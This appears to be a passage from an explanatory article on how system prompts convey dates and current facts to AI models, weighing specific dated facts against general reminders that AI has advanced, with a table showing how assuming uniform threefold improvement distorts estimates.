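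The prompt has much less about abilities. It describes Opus 5 as "a powerful model for complex challenges" and lists products and features, but gives no test scores, running times or energy figures. Like the Fable 5 prompt, it sends users to a support page for prices. It includes the model's name and the date, but any estimate the model gives of how well it would do on a freelance project is still a guess.

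The prompt also uses a relative date where a calendar date would have stayed correct. In November it still described the system that redirects some of Fable's requests to Opus as "very recent", although Anthropic had introduced such redirection with Fable 5 in June.

Sometimes developers add a single fact to the prompt to fix a known mistake. According to Willison, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 included the fact that Donald Trump was the current US president, which the model might otherwise deny, and the date of the inauguration. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, whose knowledge ran to January 2026.

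Without such facts, a model can get even basic facts about itself wrong. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users reported that GPT-5.5 gave its cutoff as June 2024, while OpenAI's documentation gave December 1, 2025. Forum staff replied that the model's answer might be outdated, requests might be going to a different model, or the documentation might be wrong.

The system prompt a user gets may differ from the published one. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, for current models the company publishes one version, used in some chats with web search turned off. Prompts for chats with search turned on could contain different advice about when to search.

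### A specific fact or a general instruction

A developer can't list every current figure about AI in a system prompt, but could include a general instruction instead, such as "AI has advanced since your cutoff, so assume that systems are better than you remember." Nobody appears to have tested this on figures about AI.

Its weakness is that it omits the size of the change and, for measures such as energy use and running time, the direction. A model might respond by assuming a threefold improvement in everything, with success rates tripling and energy use and running times falling to a third.

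| Figure | Value before the instruction | Better value | After assuming a threefold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 41.3% | 7.5% |
| Energy for an ordinary chatbot query | 2.9 Wh | about 0.3 Wh | about 1 Wh |
| Energy for a heavy user's prompt to a coding agent | 2.9 Wh | about 150 Wh | about 1 Wh |
| GPT-6 Astra's median running time in *AgentTime* | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |

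The first two figures improve but are still far off. The third gets worse because agents do much more work per prompt than the chatbots of 2023 did. The last goes from 50% too high to 50% too low.

The risk of overcorrection is greatest when a model estimates its own chance of success. Models already overestimate how often they will succeed at difficult tasks, so a reminder that AI has improved could make them more overconfident. Before adding such a reminder, a developer should check whether the model underestimates its success on the relevant kind of task.

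A general instruction that leads a model to expect rapid progress could also make it too willing to accept claims about new systems, including invented models and exaggerated scores. Anthropic guards against this in its prompt for Opus 5 by instructing Claude neither to confirm nor to deny claims about events after May 2026 that it can't verify without a search.

The evidence suggests that models respond more to specific information about time than to general reminders. A general reminder that time had passed had little effect on when agents refreshed old results, whereas a stated limit on when advice applied changed the answers of large models almost every time. A date in the system prompt changes the year a model states, but the year implied by its verb tenses usually still lags behind. A supplied fact also covers only one figure and goes out of date.

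Developers can combine the two approaches if they use the general instruction to make the model check figures instead of telling it what to conclude. They might write in the prompt that prices, test scores and energy figures for AI change within months, and that the model should search before using one or give the date of the figure it learned in training. They could also supply dated facts for the few figures that matter most, such as the model's own price and typical speed, with a link to a page that the company keeps current.

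A test of these prompts should include some figures that haven't changed, such as the electricity used to train GPT-3. A model that lowers that number because AI has advanced since then has overcorrected.
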